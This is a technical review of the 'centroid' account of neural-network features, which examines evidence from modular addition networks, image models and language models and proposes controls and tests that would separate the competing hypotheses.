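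In the sparse-data paper, Walker and colleagues again report that the transformer's alignment correlates with its test accuracy. They also found that the penalty sped up grokking in a different network, which had one hidden layer of 256 neurons that square their inputs and was trained to add modulo 61. Over ten random initialisations, this network grokked after an average of 265 passes through the data without the penalty and 166 with it, or 1.6 times faster. The penalty made grokking more than six times faster on two tasks with handwritten digits and almost twenty times faster on a parity task.

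These experiments show that limiting the Jacobian can help a network generalise, but they do not test whether centroids represent features. Perfect alignment would count against the hypothesis here, because a perfectly aligned centroid is a rescaled copy of the input and contains only the linear directions that the input already has. For addition modulo 7, a network could receive two lists of seven entries, one for each number, with a 1 marking the number and zeros elsewhere. The inputs for 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 then have no 1 in common, so their cosine is 0, although both sums equal 1 modulo 7. The inputs for 3 + 5 and 3 + 4 share a 1 and have a cosine of 0.5, although their sums differ. Aligned centroids would have the same cosines, so they would group pairs by shared numbers rather than by sum.

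### Logits that cancel

The transformer's centroid may also be close to zero. The following calculation, which is original to this report, takes the ideal algorithm from the previous section:

logit(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For one frequency, as c runs through all p candidates, the cosines are the horizontal coordinates of p evenly spaced points on a circle. The average of these points is the circle's centre, so the cosines sum to zero.

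A zero sum at every pair of numbers is not quite enough, because the centroid is the gradient of the sum and depends on nearby vectors that represent no pair. But for each frequency, the ideal network computes

u cos(2πkc/p) + v sin(2πkc/p)

where only u and v depend on the input. Over all c, this adds up to zero whatever u and v are. The sum of the logits is therefore zero for every possible input vector, and so is its gradient. The same holds for the pizza algorithm, whose logits have this form too, and for the single-hidden-layer networks of He and colleagues to the extent that each neuron's output weights form a wave.

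Trained networks only approximate the ideal. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the loss, so training can leave a non-zero sum. Weight decay tends to reduce this sum, but optimisers such as AdamW can keep it from reaching zero.

Alignment is a cosine, so it does not depend on the centroid's length. At the input (2, 1), the centroids (0.002, 0.001) and (200, 100) both have an alignment of 1. The transformer's alignment curves may therefore describe a small remainder of the centroid that has no effect on the transformer's answers. *GrokAlign* gives centroid lengths for some other networks, and measuring them for this transformer would help settle the question.

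Walker and colleagues acknowledge in the sparse-data paper that their theory predicts zero centroids for a softmax loss. They say this is not an issue because it "simply implies" that the output is linear across the last few hidden layers. That does not follow, since a network with the logits ReLU(x) and −ReLU(x) has a zero centroid everywhere, but both outputs bend at x = 0. Walker and colleagues also observed alignment in image classifiers when the sub-component began at an intermediate layer. For the ideal addition network, the centroid would still be zero if the sub-component began later, because the logits would still sum to zero.

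### Gradients that keep the logits separate

Other gradient measures avoid the cancellation by not adding the logits together. Zhong and colleagues used one of them, gradient symmetricity, to compare the clock and pizza algorithms. For a pair a, b and a candidate c, they computed the gradients of logit(c) with respect to the embeddings of a and b. They then averaged the cosine between the two gradients over 100 random choices of a, b and c.

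With A, B and C for the angles of a, b and c at one frequency, the clock's two gradients are

(cos(C − B), sin(C − B)) and (cos(C − A), sin(C − A))

The cosine between the two gradients is cos(A − B). For p = 7 and k = 1, it is 1 for inputs 4 and 4, and −0.22 for inputs 3 and 5. Its average over all pairs is zero. In the pizza algorithm, the two embeddings affect the output only through their midpoint, so the gradients are identical and the cosine is always 1.

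Zhong's team measured a gradient symmetricity of 99.37% in their constant-attention network and 33.36% in the one with ordinary attention. The second figure is well above the zero of an ideal clock, which fits the later finding by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that transformers with ordinary attention still share much of the pizza's geometry. A centroid would miss the difference between the two algorithms because it sums the gradients over all candidate answers c, and that sum is zero for both. The clock's gradients cancel because they point in evenly spaced directions around a circle.

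The average gradient outer product goes further and combines all the logits' gradients without letting them cancel:

G = average over inputs of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

For a direction v, vᵀGv is the average squared size of the output's response to a small step along v. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) used G to solve modular arithmetic with a recursive feature machine, which is not a neural network. It repeatedly fits a predictor that compares each new input with the training examples, computes G for that predictor, and uses G to redefine the distance between inputs. Test accuracy went from near zero to perfect although the training loss was zero throughout. As accuracy rose, G became block-circulant, a form the researchers also found in neural networks that had solved the task. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right,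 with the last entry moved to the front.

The ideal clock has this form. With p = 7, k = 1 and each number given as a list with a single 1, the derivative of logit(c) with respect to entry j of the first list is cos(2π(j + b − c)/7). Multiplying these derivatives for entries i and j and adding over c gives 3.5 cos(2π(i − j)/7), whatever the input. The first two rows of that block of G are:

| Entry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
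|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 3.50 | 2.18 | −0.78 | −3.15 | −3.15 | −0.78 | 2.18 |
| Row 1 | 2.18 | 3.50 | 2.18 | −0.78 | −3.15 | −3.15 | −0.78 |

The block gives weight to only two directions, the cosine and sine of frequency 1, so G recovers the circle the network uses. The circulant form alone is weaker evidence, because the waves of every frequency are eigenvectors of every circulant matrix. The eigenvalues indicate which frequencies matter. If the network used all three frequencies equally, the block would have 10.5 on its diagonal and −1.75 everywhere else, and the eigenvalues would be the same for all three.

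Centroids have a matrix of the same kind, their second moment:

average of μ(x)μ(x)ᵀ = average of J(x)ᵀ11ᵀJ(x)

The only difference from G is the matrix 11ᵀ in the middle, whose entries are all 1. If g_c is the gradient of logit(c), then JᵀJ is the sum of g_c g_cᵀ over the logits, while Jᵀ11ᵀJ also includes the products g_c g_dᵀ for different logits c and d. In the ideal clock, these extra products exactly cancel the sum in JᵀJ, so the second moment of the centroids is zero even though G has the entries shown above.

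Every direction in the centroids' second moment is also in G, but G can contain directions that the centroids lack. The inclusion holds because if the outputs never respond to a direction v, then Jv = 0 at every input, so v·μ, the sum of the entries of Jv, is also zero.

Replacing the vector of ones with random signs would remove the systematic cancellation. If the entries of r are independently chosen as 1 or −1, the products of different logits' gradients average to zero over many choices of r, so the average of JᵀrrᵀJ is JᵀJ. Each choice takes one backward pass, the same as a centroid. Walker and colleagues already use random output vectors in GrokAlign to estimate the size of the Jacobian. Using the same few choices of r for every input would make the resulting vectors comparable across inputs, as centroids are.

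However, G's success does not support the centroid hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns how the vectors for individual inputs are arranged, but G is one matrix for a whole data set, so it cannot show which inputs have a feature.

### Tangent directions in a network with two tasks

A November 2026 experiment comes closer to a test with known features, although it uses a different part of the Jacobian. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 53 and reproduce a list of eight values, two of them non-zero. A block of 256 GELU neurons and a linear path led to a 16-dimensional activation, from which the output layers computed both answers.

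The team first located the features. They set the list to zero and varied the numbers, then did the reverse. For the addition task, 99.5% of the variance was in four dimensions, which held circles for frequencies 10 and 19. For the list, 99.7% was in eight dimensions.

Their method uses the tangent space, the set of directions in which an activation moves when the input changes slightly. If a value is stored along a fixed direction, changing it moves the activation along that direction. On a circle, the activation moves perpendicular to itself. For p = 7 and k = 1, the number 1 is at (0.62, 0.78) and the step from 0 to 2 is (−1.22, 0.97), so their dot product is zero. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the list and remove the circles, and projecting onto the perpendicular directions should do the opposite.

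Mackey and colleagues computed the tangent directions by multiplying small changes in the input by the Jacobian of the layers before the activation. These directions matched the known ones almost perfectly. When they replaced each activation with its tangent part, the network still reproduced the list, but its accuracy on addition fell to chance. Using the perpendicular part instead preserved addition but badly damaged the network's reproduction of the list. Estimating the tangent directions from neighbouring activations, without a Jacobian, was less accurate.

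They also trained a sparse autoencoder with 28 dictionary directions on the same activations. It used 22 to cover the two circles in patches and the other 6 for the list. The share of each direction that lay outside the tangent space predicted how strongly that direction was tied to addition, with an R² of 0.9988.

The team point out that this setting is favourable. The features need only 12 of the 16 dimensions, so they can be orthogonal, and the circles are nearly perfect. The team also trained the network on all 2,809 pairs, so the experiment provides no evidence about grokking.

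The more important limitation for the centroid hypothesis is the direction of the Jacobian. The tangent space depends on how the input affects the activation, while a centroid depends on how a sub-component's input affects its output. A tangent method would therefore find features that later layers ignore as easily as features they use. A version that started from the output weights located the features about as well, but both tasks affected the output, so the experiment did not test whether this version excludes unused features.

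### A layer of evenly spread neurons

Sub-components that end before the logits avoid the cancellation. A second calculation, also original to this report, uses a single hidden layer of N ReLU neurons without biases. The layer's input h is the sum of the two numbers' points on one circle, as in the pizza algorithm. The neurons' weight vectors have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions.

The centroid is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, and the active neurons are those within 90° of h. The parts of these vectors perpendicular to h cancel. A neuron at an angle t from h contributes cos t along h, and there are N/2π neurons per radian, so the total is (N/2π) times the integral of cos t from −90° to 90°. That integral is 2, which gives

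μ(h) ≈ (N/π) · h/‖h‖

The centroid points in nearly the same direction as h, within 0.35° for 512 neurons, but its length stays the same whatever the length of h. For p = 7 and k = 1, these are the four pairs that sum to 3:

| Pair | Length of h | Direction of h | Centroid, in units of N/π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 | 0.445 | 77.1° | (0.22, 0.97) |
| 1, 2 | 1.802 | 77.1° | (0.22, 0.97) |
| 4, 6 | 1.247 | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
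| 5, 5 | 2 | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |

All four centroids lie on one line through the centre, and each of the other six sums has its own line, as the centroid hypothesis predicts. But the activation vectors h lie on the same lines, so this case does not distinguish between the two hypotheses.

A wide, untrained layer behind the same circular embeddings would also have an alignment close to 1. Its random weight vectors would point in all directions about equally often, so it would produce nearly the same centroids.

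The centroids differ from h in that they discard its length, 2|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which depends on the difference between the numbers. The correct answer does not depend on this difference, but in a pizza network the length of h affects how far the correct logit leads the others, so the centroids omit information that affects the output.

The comparison gets worse for centroids if it includes the layer's output activations. A ReLU's output can be written as (z + |z|)/2, and |z| is the same for h and −h. With the angle of each neuron's weight vector written as tᵢ, weighting the outputs by cos 2tᵢ and adding them gives approximately

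(N/3π) · ‖h‖ · cos(2πk(a + b)/p)

This is a linear readout, and it has the same sign for all four pairs in the table. Together with the matching sine, it is enough to pick the right sum. No linear readout of the centroids can pick the right sum, because each sum has points on both sides of the centre. No linear readout can separate the pizza's midpoints for the same reason.

The Fourier fraction measures this as the share of variance that depends only on a + b. For a large modulus, it is about 0.11 for the output activations of the evenly spread layer, close to what Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured in trained networks. It is 1/p² for the centroids, or 0.02 for p = 7 and 0.001 for p = 31, and exactly zero for the vectors h.

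Ending the sub-component at a later layer would not change this. If a network identifies a line regardless of which side of the centre h is on, then f(−h) = f(h). Differentiating both sides gives J(−h) = −J(h), so the centroids for h and −h are opposite wherever the sub-component ends.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that it only requires each sum's centroids to lie along a line, which they do. The problem is also specific to the pizza algorithm. If attention has already computed the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, a layer of evenly spread neurons has one centroid per sum, and a linear classifier can distinguish the sums by their centroids. But it can also distinguish them using the activations that enter the layer, so this case does not favour centroids either.

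### A test that would separate the hypotheses

A more informative test would use a feature that is present in the activations but does not affect the output. Researchers could create one by training the network of Mackey and colleagues on both tasks, then deleting the output weights for the list. A probe would still read the list from the 16-dimensional activation exactly as well as before, but the list could affect the remaining outputs only by influencing the addition logits. Researchers could rule out that influence by swapping lists between inputs and checking that the sums do not change. The activation account gives no reason for the list's directions to disappear, but the centroid account predicts that they will, while the Fourier features remain.

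The sub-component would have to include the output layer, because otherwise deleting that layer's weights could not change the centroids. But the 53 addition logits would then largely cancel. The whole network's centroid would probably reflect the list and not the addition before the deletion, and might be close to zero afterwards. Researchers should therefore choose two measures in advance, the ordinary centroid and the version with random signs. If only the version with random signs succeeded, that would support using gradients to find features, but not defining a centroid as a plain sum of rows. Researchers should also include G, a simpler gradient measure, because centroids add little if it does better.

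Networks trained only on addition may contain partly unused features. Zhong and colleagues found three extra circles alongside the three main ones in the embeddings of their constant-attention network. They suggest that the extra circles compensate for the main circles' errors early in training and that weight decay later makes them less important. The extra circles alone gave 16.7% accuracy, compared with 1.7% for guessing. A probe on the embeddings could detect all six circles. If centroids reflect which features a network uses, the extra circles should be much weaker in the centroids than in the embeddings.

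Testing several frequencies is stricter than testing one, because a single frequency would show up in both the centroids and the activations. With p = 59 there are 29 possible frequencies. For each one, researchers can measure how much the loss rises when they remove it and what share of the variance lies in its plane, separately for centroids and activations. The centroid hypothesis gains support if the centroid shares predict the rise in loss better than the activation shares do.

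Two untrained controls are necessary. One is the complete network with random weights. The other keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the hidden layer. This second control is needed because evenly spread neurons reproduce the lines in their input even without training, so a pattern that still appears in it comes from the embeddings.

Researchers also have to fix the criteria before they see the results. For their main grokking experiment, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose the stretch of training to analyse before starting 20 runs with new random weights and new training pairs. A centroid test could fix the sub-component, the rule for scoring frequencies and the threshold for calling the list absent, then apply them to new networks. It should also hold out some pairs from training, so that the features come from a network that has generalised.

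The last step is to remove the directions found. This is easier than changing a centroid itself, because centroids lie in the same space as the activations that enter the sub-component, so a plane found among the centroids can be projected out of those activations while the rest of the network runs as usual. Researchers could compare the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing planes found in the activations by principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, the plane of an unused feature, and random planes, with the same number of dimensions removed each time. If removing the centroid planes reduced accuracy no more than removing the activation planes, looking among centroids would have no demonstrated advantage for this task, even if every centroid lay on the predicted line.

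## Evidence from pretrained image and language models

Walker and colleagues also applied centroids to large models that other groups had trained on photographs or text. These experiments are closer to everyday interpretability research than experiments on a modular addition network, but they are harder to judge because nobody has a full list of the features that such a large model uses.

### Texture classes in ResNet50

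The simplest experiment used ResNet50, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. Walker and colleagues took pictures from two classes of a texture dataset and computed their centroids at the network's fourth layer. They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The centroids of the two classes separated into distinct linear directions.

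The separation of the two textures is better evidence than a probe's accuracy would be, because principal component analysis does not use the labels. With enough dimensions, a probe can separate almost any two groups. The textures can separate in the leading principal components only if the difference between them accounts for much of the variation among the centroids.

The dataset has 47 texture classes, which make 1,081 pairs, and the published plot covers one of them. There is no matching plot for activations or for an untrained network. Textures differ in simple ways, such as the spacing of their lines, so an untrained network's random filters might separate them too. The plot shows that centroids can reflect texture, but not whether activations do so equally well or whether ResNet50 uses the difference.

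### Sparse dictionaries from DINOv2

DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. Walker and colleagues trained TopK sparse autoencoders on vectors from its last MLP block, using activations for some autoencoders and centroids for others. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest coefficients for each vector and sets the rest to zero. The images came from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes.

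Walker and colleagues compared the dictionaries by training linear probes to predict a picture's class from the dictionary directions active for it. On Imagenette's test pictures, the probes were more accurate with the centroid dictionaries. More of the centroid directions were also active at least occasionally on these pictures. They concluded that the centroid dictionaries were less likely to contain spurious features.

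Neither measure tests whether DINOv2 uses the directions. Probe accuracy shows only that the class can be decoded, and Walker and colleagues consider this kind of evidence insufficient when it comes from activations. DINOv2 does not output class labels, so a direction could help a probe predict the class without affecting the model's output.

The firing counts are even less informative, because a TopK autoencoder with k = 32 produces up to 32,000 firings on 1,000 vectors, whether those vectors are activations or centroids. If more directions fire, the same total is spread over more of the dictionary. Directions that never fire are a common problem in training sparse autoencoders and can result from the scale of the input vectors or the learning rate.

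Walker and colleagues also compared the dictionaries by eye. They chose a picture of a golf ball and found the eight pictures whose active directions overlapped most with its own. With the centroid dictionary, all eight showed white golf balls with black text. With the activation dictionary, some of the balls were orange, and the team saw no clear theme. But golf balls of any colour are also a theme, so this example does not favour either dictionary.

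Walker and colleagues tested for spurious features more directly by comparing DINOv2 with DINOv3, a later model in the same series. They matched each direction in a DINOv2 dictionary to the most similar direction in a DINOv3 dictionary. The centroid directions generally had close matches, while many activation directions had a best cosine similarity of only about 0.4. They argued that DINOv3 refines the features of DINOv2, so real features should recur and the poorly matched directions are probably artefacts.

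This argument assumes that the two models use the same coordinates, which separately trained networks usually do not. Suppose one network stores two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another stores the same two features rotated by 45°. The highest cosine similarity between a direction in one network and any feature direction in the other is 0.71, although the features are identical. Murphy and Brostow (2026) avoided this problem in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* by fitting a rotation between two models before carrying a direction from one to the other.

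A cosine of 0.4 is not necessarily low, either. Among 5,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.13. Real vectors are not spread evenly in all directions, so the chance level may be higher, and researchers would have to measure it.

The high cosines between centroids may come from an offset that both models share. If the sub-component included the residual connection around the MLP block, every centroid in both models would contain the same vector of ones. Two copies of that vector have a cosine of about 0.8 after independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each entry, even if they have no features in common. Subtracting each model's average centroid would remove the offset. A fairer comparison would then fit a rotation on some of the pictures and measure the matches on others, for both centroids and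 activations.

In a related test, Walker and colleagues compared centroids from DINOv2 with those from BLOOM language models and found that the similarity rose with the size of the language model. They connect this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models form increasingly similar representations as they become more capable. They acknowledge that the test considers only the best matches, not how the full sets of features correspond.

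### A known neuron in GPT2-Large

Walker and colleagues also scored individual neurons in a language model, with the same measure that they had used on the star network. They alter neuron i, recompute the centroid, and measure the relative change:

attribution(i) = average over x of ‖μ(x) − μ⁽ⁱ⁾(x)‖ / ‖μ(x)‖

Here μ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) is the centroid with the neuron altered, and the average runs over a chosen set of inputs. The two-layer toy network from earlier, y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 3h₃, has the centroid (−7, 8) at the input (2, 1). Switching off each neuron in turn gives:

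| Neuron switched off | Term removed from the centroid | Attribution | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) | 0.42 | −8 |
| 2 | (−3, 1) | 0.30 | +5 |
| 3 | (−6, 3) | 0.63 | −3 |

The third neuron has the highest attribution but the smallest effect on the output. Attribution measures how much a neuron contributes to the network's sensitivity at that input, which can differ from its effect on the output.

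Walker and colleagues tested the formula on a neuron with a known role. In 2023, Clement and Joseph had patched the neurons in layer 31 of GPT2-Large one at a time and found that neuron 892 promotes the word "an". Walker and colleagues used a prompt that ends "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". They sampled 256 points close to the last token's vector at the input of the MLP block, then scored every neuron in the block.

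Neuron 892 ranked at about the 99.8th percentile of the block's 5,120 neurons, so only about ten scored as high. The scores varied little between random samples, and the neuron's percentile was stable across neighbourhoods of different sizes. Patching requires running the rest of the model for each neuron, while attribution involves only one block, so a reliable filter of this kind would save a lot of computation.

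However, the formula does not refer to "an" at all. The block has a single hidden layer, so switching off a neuron removes one term from the centroid. At each point, the attribution is therefore

|slope| × |sum of outgoing weights| × ‖incoming weights‖ / ‖μ(x)‖

where the slope is that of the nonlinearity at the neuron's current sum. A neuron with large weights will score highly on any prompt that activates it, whichever word it promotes. GPT-2's later layers also ignore the sum of a neuron's outgoing weights, as explained earlier, so two neurons with the same effect on the model's predictions could have very different scores.

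So far, the centroid formula has recovered one known neuron, neuron 892, on one prompt. The neuron's rank on other prompts would help to show what its high score means. If it ranked equally high where "a" is the right word, the score would be little evidence of its role in predicting "an". A broader test would score many neurons on many prompts and compare the scores with the measured effects of patching. It should include attribution patching, an existing method that uses gradients to estimate how each neuron affects a chosen output, such as the logit for "an".

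### Truth probes in Llama-3.1-8B

The language-model probes are mass-mean probes, a method from Marks and Tegmark. A mass-mean probe's direction is the average vector for one label minus the average for the other. Walker and colleagues built two such probes from the MLP block in the twelfth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one from activations and one from centroids.

Walker and colleagues trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's "likely" dataset, whose labels record whether a token is a likely or unlikely continuation of a non-factual text, and tested them on datasets of true and false statements. The centroid probe generalised better. Because the training data concerned the model's outputs and not facts, they concluded that centroids reflect what the model does when it produces a true statement, not how it represents truth.

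A simpler explanation is that both tasks involve plausibility. "Paris is in France" is true, and it is also more predictable than "Paris is in Japan", so a probe for likely text could sort many factual statements correctly without detecting truth. Better transfer might then mean that the centroid probe responds more strongly to plausibility. Researchers could separate truth from plausibility by using statements whose true version is the less likely text, such as corrections of popular misconceptions.

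The conclusion about actions also needs to be tested with an intervention. The probe's direction lies in the space of vectors that enter the MLP block, so researchers could add it to those vectors and see whether the model's judgements change. Walker and colleagues did not steer any of the models with centroid directions. Such a test matters because many of the directions that Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe weighted heavily in Gemma had little effect on the model's answers.

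In this experiment, centroids also took almost five times as long to extract as activations, far above Walker and colleagues' general estimate of 10–15% extra. They consider the difference minor compared with the time it takes to load the model and save the vectors.

The gap is larger than the mathematics requires. Carrying a gradient back through one MLP block takes about as much computation as running the block forwards, and the model has to run through twelve layers to produce this block's output, so the extra work should be less than a tenth of the total. The implementation is probably the cause, perhaps because it uses smaller batches, and a better one might come close to the original estimate.

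### Centroids as saliency maps

A centroid computed from an image's pixels can serve as a saliency map. Walker and colleagues found that the centroid of ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional image classifier, faintly resembled the input image. Averaging the centroids of many slightly altered copies of the input gave a much clearer image, which they call a local centroid. The technique resembles SmoothGrad, an earlier method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an input.

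The local centroid was even clearer for a ConvNeXt-L trained to withstand adversarial attacks. For Swin-B, a vision transformer, the windows of an aircraft appeared in the local centroid of the whole network but not in that of the network up to a hidden layer. Walker and colleagues infer that the windows are a feature of the later layers.

This experiment has the best control of those on pretrained models. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some gradient-based saliency maps look much the same for trained and untrained networks. Local centroids of randomly initialised networks, by contrast, contained no recognisable information, so the centroid images depend on what the networks learned in training.

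These maps may still not show what a classifier relies on. Walker and colleagues expect a good network's centroid to align with its input, but a perfectly aligned centroid would be a rescaled copy of the input image and would highlight the background as much as the object. The centroid also sums over all the logits, so the map does not show which parts of the image favour one class over another. Srinivas and Fleuret's theory suggests another reason why the maps resemble images. Gradients that follow the density of the training images would look like typical images whatever the classifier uses to decide.

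Researchers could test this by blurring the areas that a local centroid highlights and measuring how much the predicted probabilities change. They could then do the same for areas chosen by SmoothGrad and for random areas of the same size.

### Which baselines are needed

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists false positives for all the main methods in these experiments. Saliency maps can look plausible even after researchers randomise a network's weights. Probes can read information from random embeddings, and sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable directions in untrained transformers. Methods that intervene on a network can also produce explanations for random networks. A clear theme in a centroid dictionary is therefore weak evidence unless the same analysis fails to find one in a suitable control.

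The paper describes several controls besides a fully random network, and each rules out a different explanation:

- Re-initialising only the MLP block keeps everything that DINOv2's earlier layers have learned. If centroids from the random block gave equally good dictionaries, the results would come from the vectors entering the block and not from the map it has learned.
- Rotating one model's vectors at random would show how high the cosines between the DINOv2 and DINOv3 dictionaries are by chance.
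- Shuffling the labels before building the Llama probes would show how well an arbitrary direction sorts true statements from false ones.

These controls take little compute for pretrained models, because they don't require repeating the original training. Twenty randomised networks are enough for a basic significance test. If the trained network scores higher than all twenty, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

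The experiments also need better estimates of uncertainty. Few of the pretrained-model results have error bars, and those for neuron 892 cover only repeated sampling around a single prompt, not variation between prompts, neurons or models. To estimate uncertainty for the dictionaries, researchers would have to train several autoencoders from different random starting weights, since two runs on the same vectors can produce different directions.

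### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

A year before the centroid hypothesis was proposed, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used Jacobians to study what an MLP block computes. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained two sparse autoencoders together, one on the vectors entering the block and one on those leaving it. They wanted each output feature to depend on only a few input features, so that a person could follow the computation.

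Each entry of the relevant Jacobian measures how fast one output coefficient changes when one input coefficient increases. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- the error in reconstructing the block's input,
- the error in reconstructing the block's output,
- a penalty, λ/k² times the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries.

With 32,000 dictionary directions on each side and 1,000 tokens per batch, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But only k coefficients are active on each side for a given token. With k = 32, that leaves 1,024 entries per token, which Farnik and colleagues compute with a formula derived by hand. Training a pair of sparse autoencoders this way took 72 minutes on a small model, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary one.

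The method was tested on the Pythia family of language models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries. At a penalty strength of λ = 0.5, the reconstructed vectors preserved the model's performance almost as well as those from ordinary sparse autoencoders. Stronger penalties did more damage, mostly to the output autoencoder. Automated interpretability ratings of the directions hardly changed.

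Farnik and colleagues also repeated their analysis on transformers with random weights, a control missing from the centroid dictionary experiments. The Jacobians were much less sparse than in the trained models, and the penalty increased their sparsity less. Ordinary interpretability ratings don't show this contrast. In earlier work by Heap and colleagues, sparse autoencoders scored about as well on random transformers as on trained ones.

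A derivative describes only small changes, so the team also checked whether it predicts larger ones. They lowered active input coefficients (median value 2.5) by 1 and recorded the effect on the output coefficients. The Jacobian predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. Some of this agreement may come from pairs where the predicted and actual changes are both close to zero, because the penalty makes such pairs common. The test still connects derivatives to actual changes within the block, and Walker and colleagues have no equivalent test for centroids.

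This method differs from centroids mainly in keeping the outputs separate, so opposite effects on two outputs do not cancel as they do in a centroid. But researchers must train two dictionaries and study the connections between them, whereas a centroid is a single vector that existing tools can take as input.

Farnik and colleagues' method covers one MLP block at a time, and their implementation does not handle the gated blocks found in most recent language models. They point out that a sparse Jacobian does not guarantee a sparse computation. Their results support studying the map a block computes as well as its activations, but the study did not test centroids.

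*Shaped SAEs* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary activations. The method averages the Jacobian from a chosen layer to the final layer, projects activations onto the directions that this average amplifies most, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the result. It is a natural competitor to centroid dictionaries because it also favours directions that affect later layers, but it still works with activations rather than another kind of vector.

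### Independent evidence

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these centroid experiments, although Walker and colleagues have released their code. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Walker's group on "centroid affinity" as one of the counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis, but they did not repeat its experiments on handwritten digits in DINOv2 and the "an" token in GPT2-Large. A feature found among centroids is also not necessarily a counterexample, because it might form a direction among activations too.

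The closest independent work uses the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It assigns each word t a direction at a chosen layer:

v_t = J̄ᵀu_t

J̄ is the Jacobian from that layer to the final layer, averaged over many texts, and u_t is the vector of output weights for the word. The formula resembles the one for a centroid, with u_t in place of the vector of ones. Unlike a centroid, v_t is fixed for each word and does not change with the input.

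Murphy and Brostow tested whether these directions control what models output. They computed the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, then rotated it into the space of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. They had fitted the rotation on 1,446 other words. When they added the result to Qwen3-VL-2B's vectors for a photograph of a dog, the model's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". Between language models, a rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. The comparisons included random directions and rotations fitted to shuffled word pairs.

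The centroid experiments lack this kind of causal test, and its success here is not evidence that steering with centroids would work. A Jacobian-lens direction is defined as the direction that, to a first approximation, most increases a particular word's score, so steering with it should have some effect. A centroid is computed from a sum over all outputs, which does not target a particular word, so the same reasoning does not apply.

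The Jacobian also did not make the models look clearly more alike than their activations did. On a scale where 1 means that two models arrange words in the same relative pattern, the Jacobian directions of different language-model families scored 0.78 in late layers. Activations scored 0.76, or 0.88 after the researchers limited extreme values. The output weights alone scored 0.64.

Mackey and colleagues found a weakness in the Jacobian lens that could also affect centroids. A model's real activations occupy only a small part of the activation space, but its Jacobian also depends on how the model would respond to steps outside that part. They proved that, under certain conditions, someone can alter the lens's readout without changing the model's outputs on real data. They then trained a small add-on that erased concepts from the readout while leaving the outputs intact.

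A two-input network shows how this could happen to a centroid. Suppose x₂ is zero in all real data. The functions x₁ and x₁ + x₁x₂ then give the same output on that data, but the first has centroid (1, 0) for every input, while the second has centroid (1, x₁), which moves along a line as x₁ changes.

A trained model's behaviour outside the data is not arbitrary, so the centroids of ordinary models may still be informative. One precaution would be to keep only the part of each derivative that lies along directions in which real activations vary. When Mackey and colleagues did this with the Jacobian lens, the lens performed substantially worse, because much of the remaining signal cancelled in the middle and late layers. Repeating the DINOv2 and Llama experiments with centroids restricted in this way would show how much of the centroids' advantage depends on inputs that the models never receive.

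## Superposition and the centroid account

Walker and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2's centroids as well as on its activations. These autoencoders learn dictionaries with more directions than there are dimensions. Superposition is the usual justification for this, but it is unclear whether centroids avoid superposition, inherit it or add to it. A model with two dimensions and five features is small enough to check by hand.

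### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks trained on artificial data. Each input x is a list of feature strengths. A strength is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and the network uses the same columns to read the features back out. Training minimises the squared error of x′, with more weight on the more important features.

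When features are usually present, a network with five features and two dimensions keeps the two most important ones, at right angles, and drops the rest. A version without the ReLU does the same however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the network keeps more features as they become rarer. It first arranges them in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When they are rare enough, all five directions form a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues saw the same progression with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

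Let w₁ to w₅ be the pentagon's directions in order, each of length 1 and 72° from the next. Two neighbours have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.309, and two directions that are not neighbours have cos 144° ≈ −0.809. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the five dot products with h are:

(1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

Everything after the first number is interference. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, and a bias slightly below −0.309 removes the positive ones too. The bias also shrinks active features. With a bias of −0.35, feature 1 comes out at 0.65 instead of 1, and a feature weaker than 0.35 disappears. Longer columns in W can make up for the shrinkage.

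The filter can also fail when two features occur together. The sum w₁ + w₃ equals 0.618w₂, so features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same vector as feature 2 alone at strength 0.618. If features can have any strength, no readout of h can distinguish these cases.

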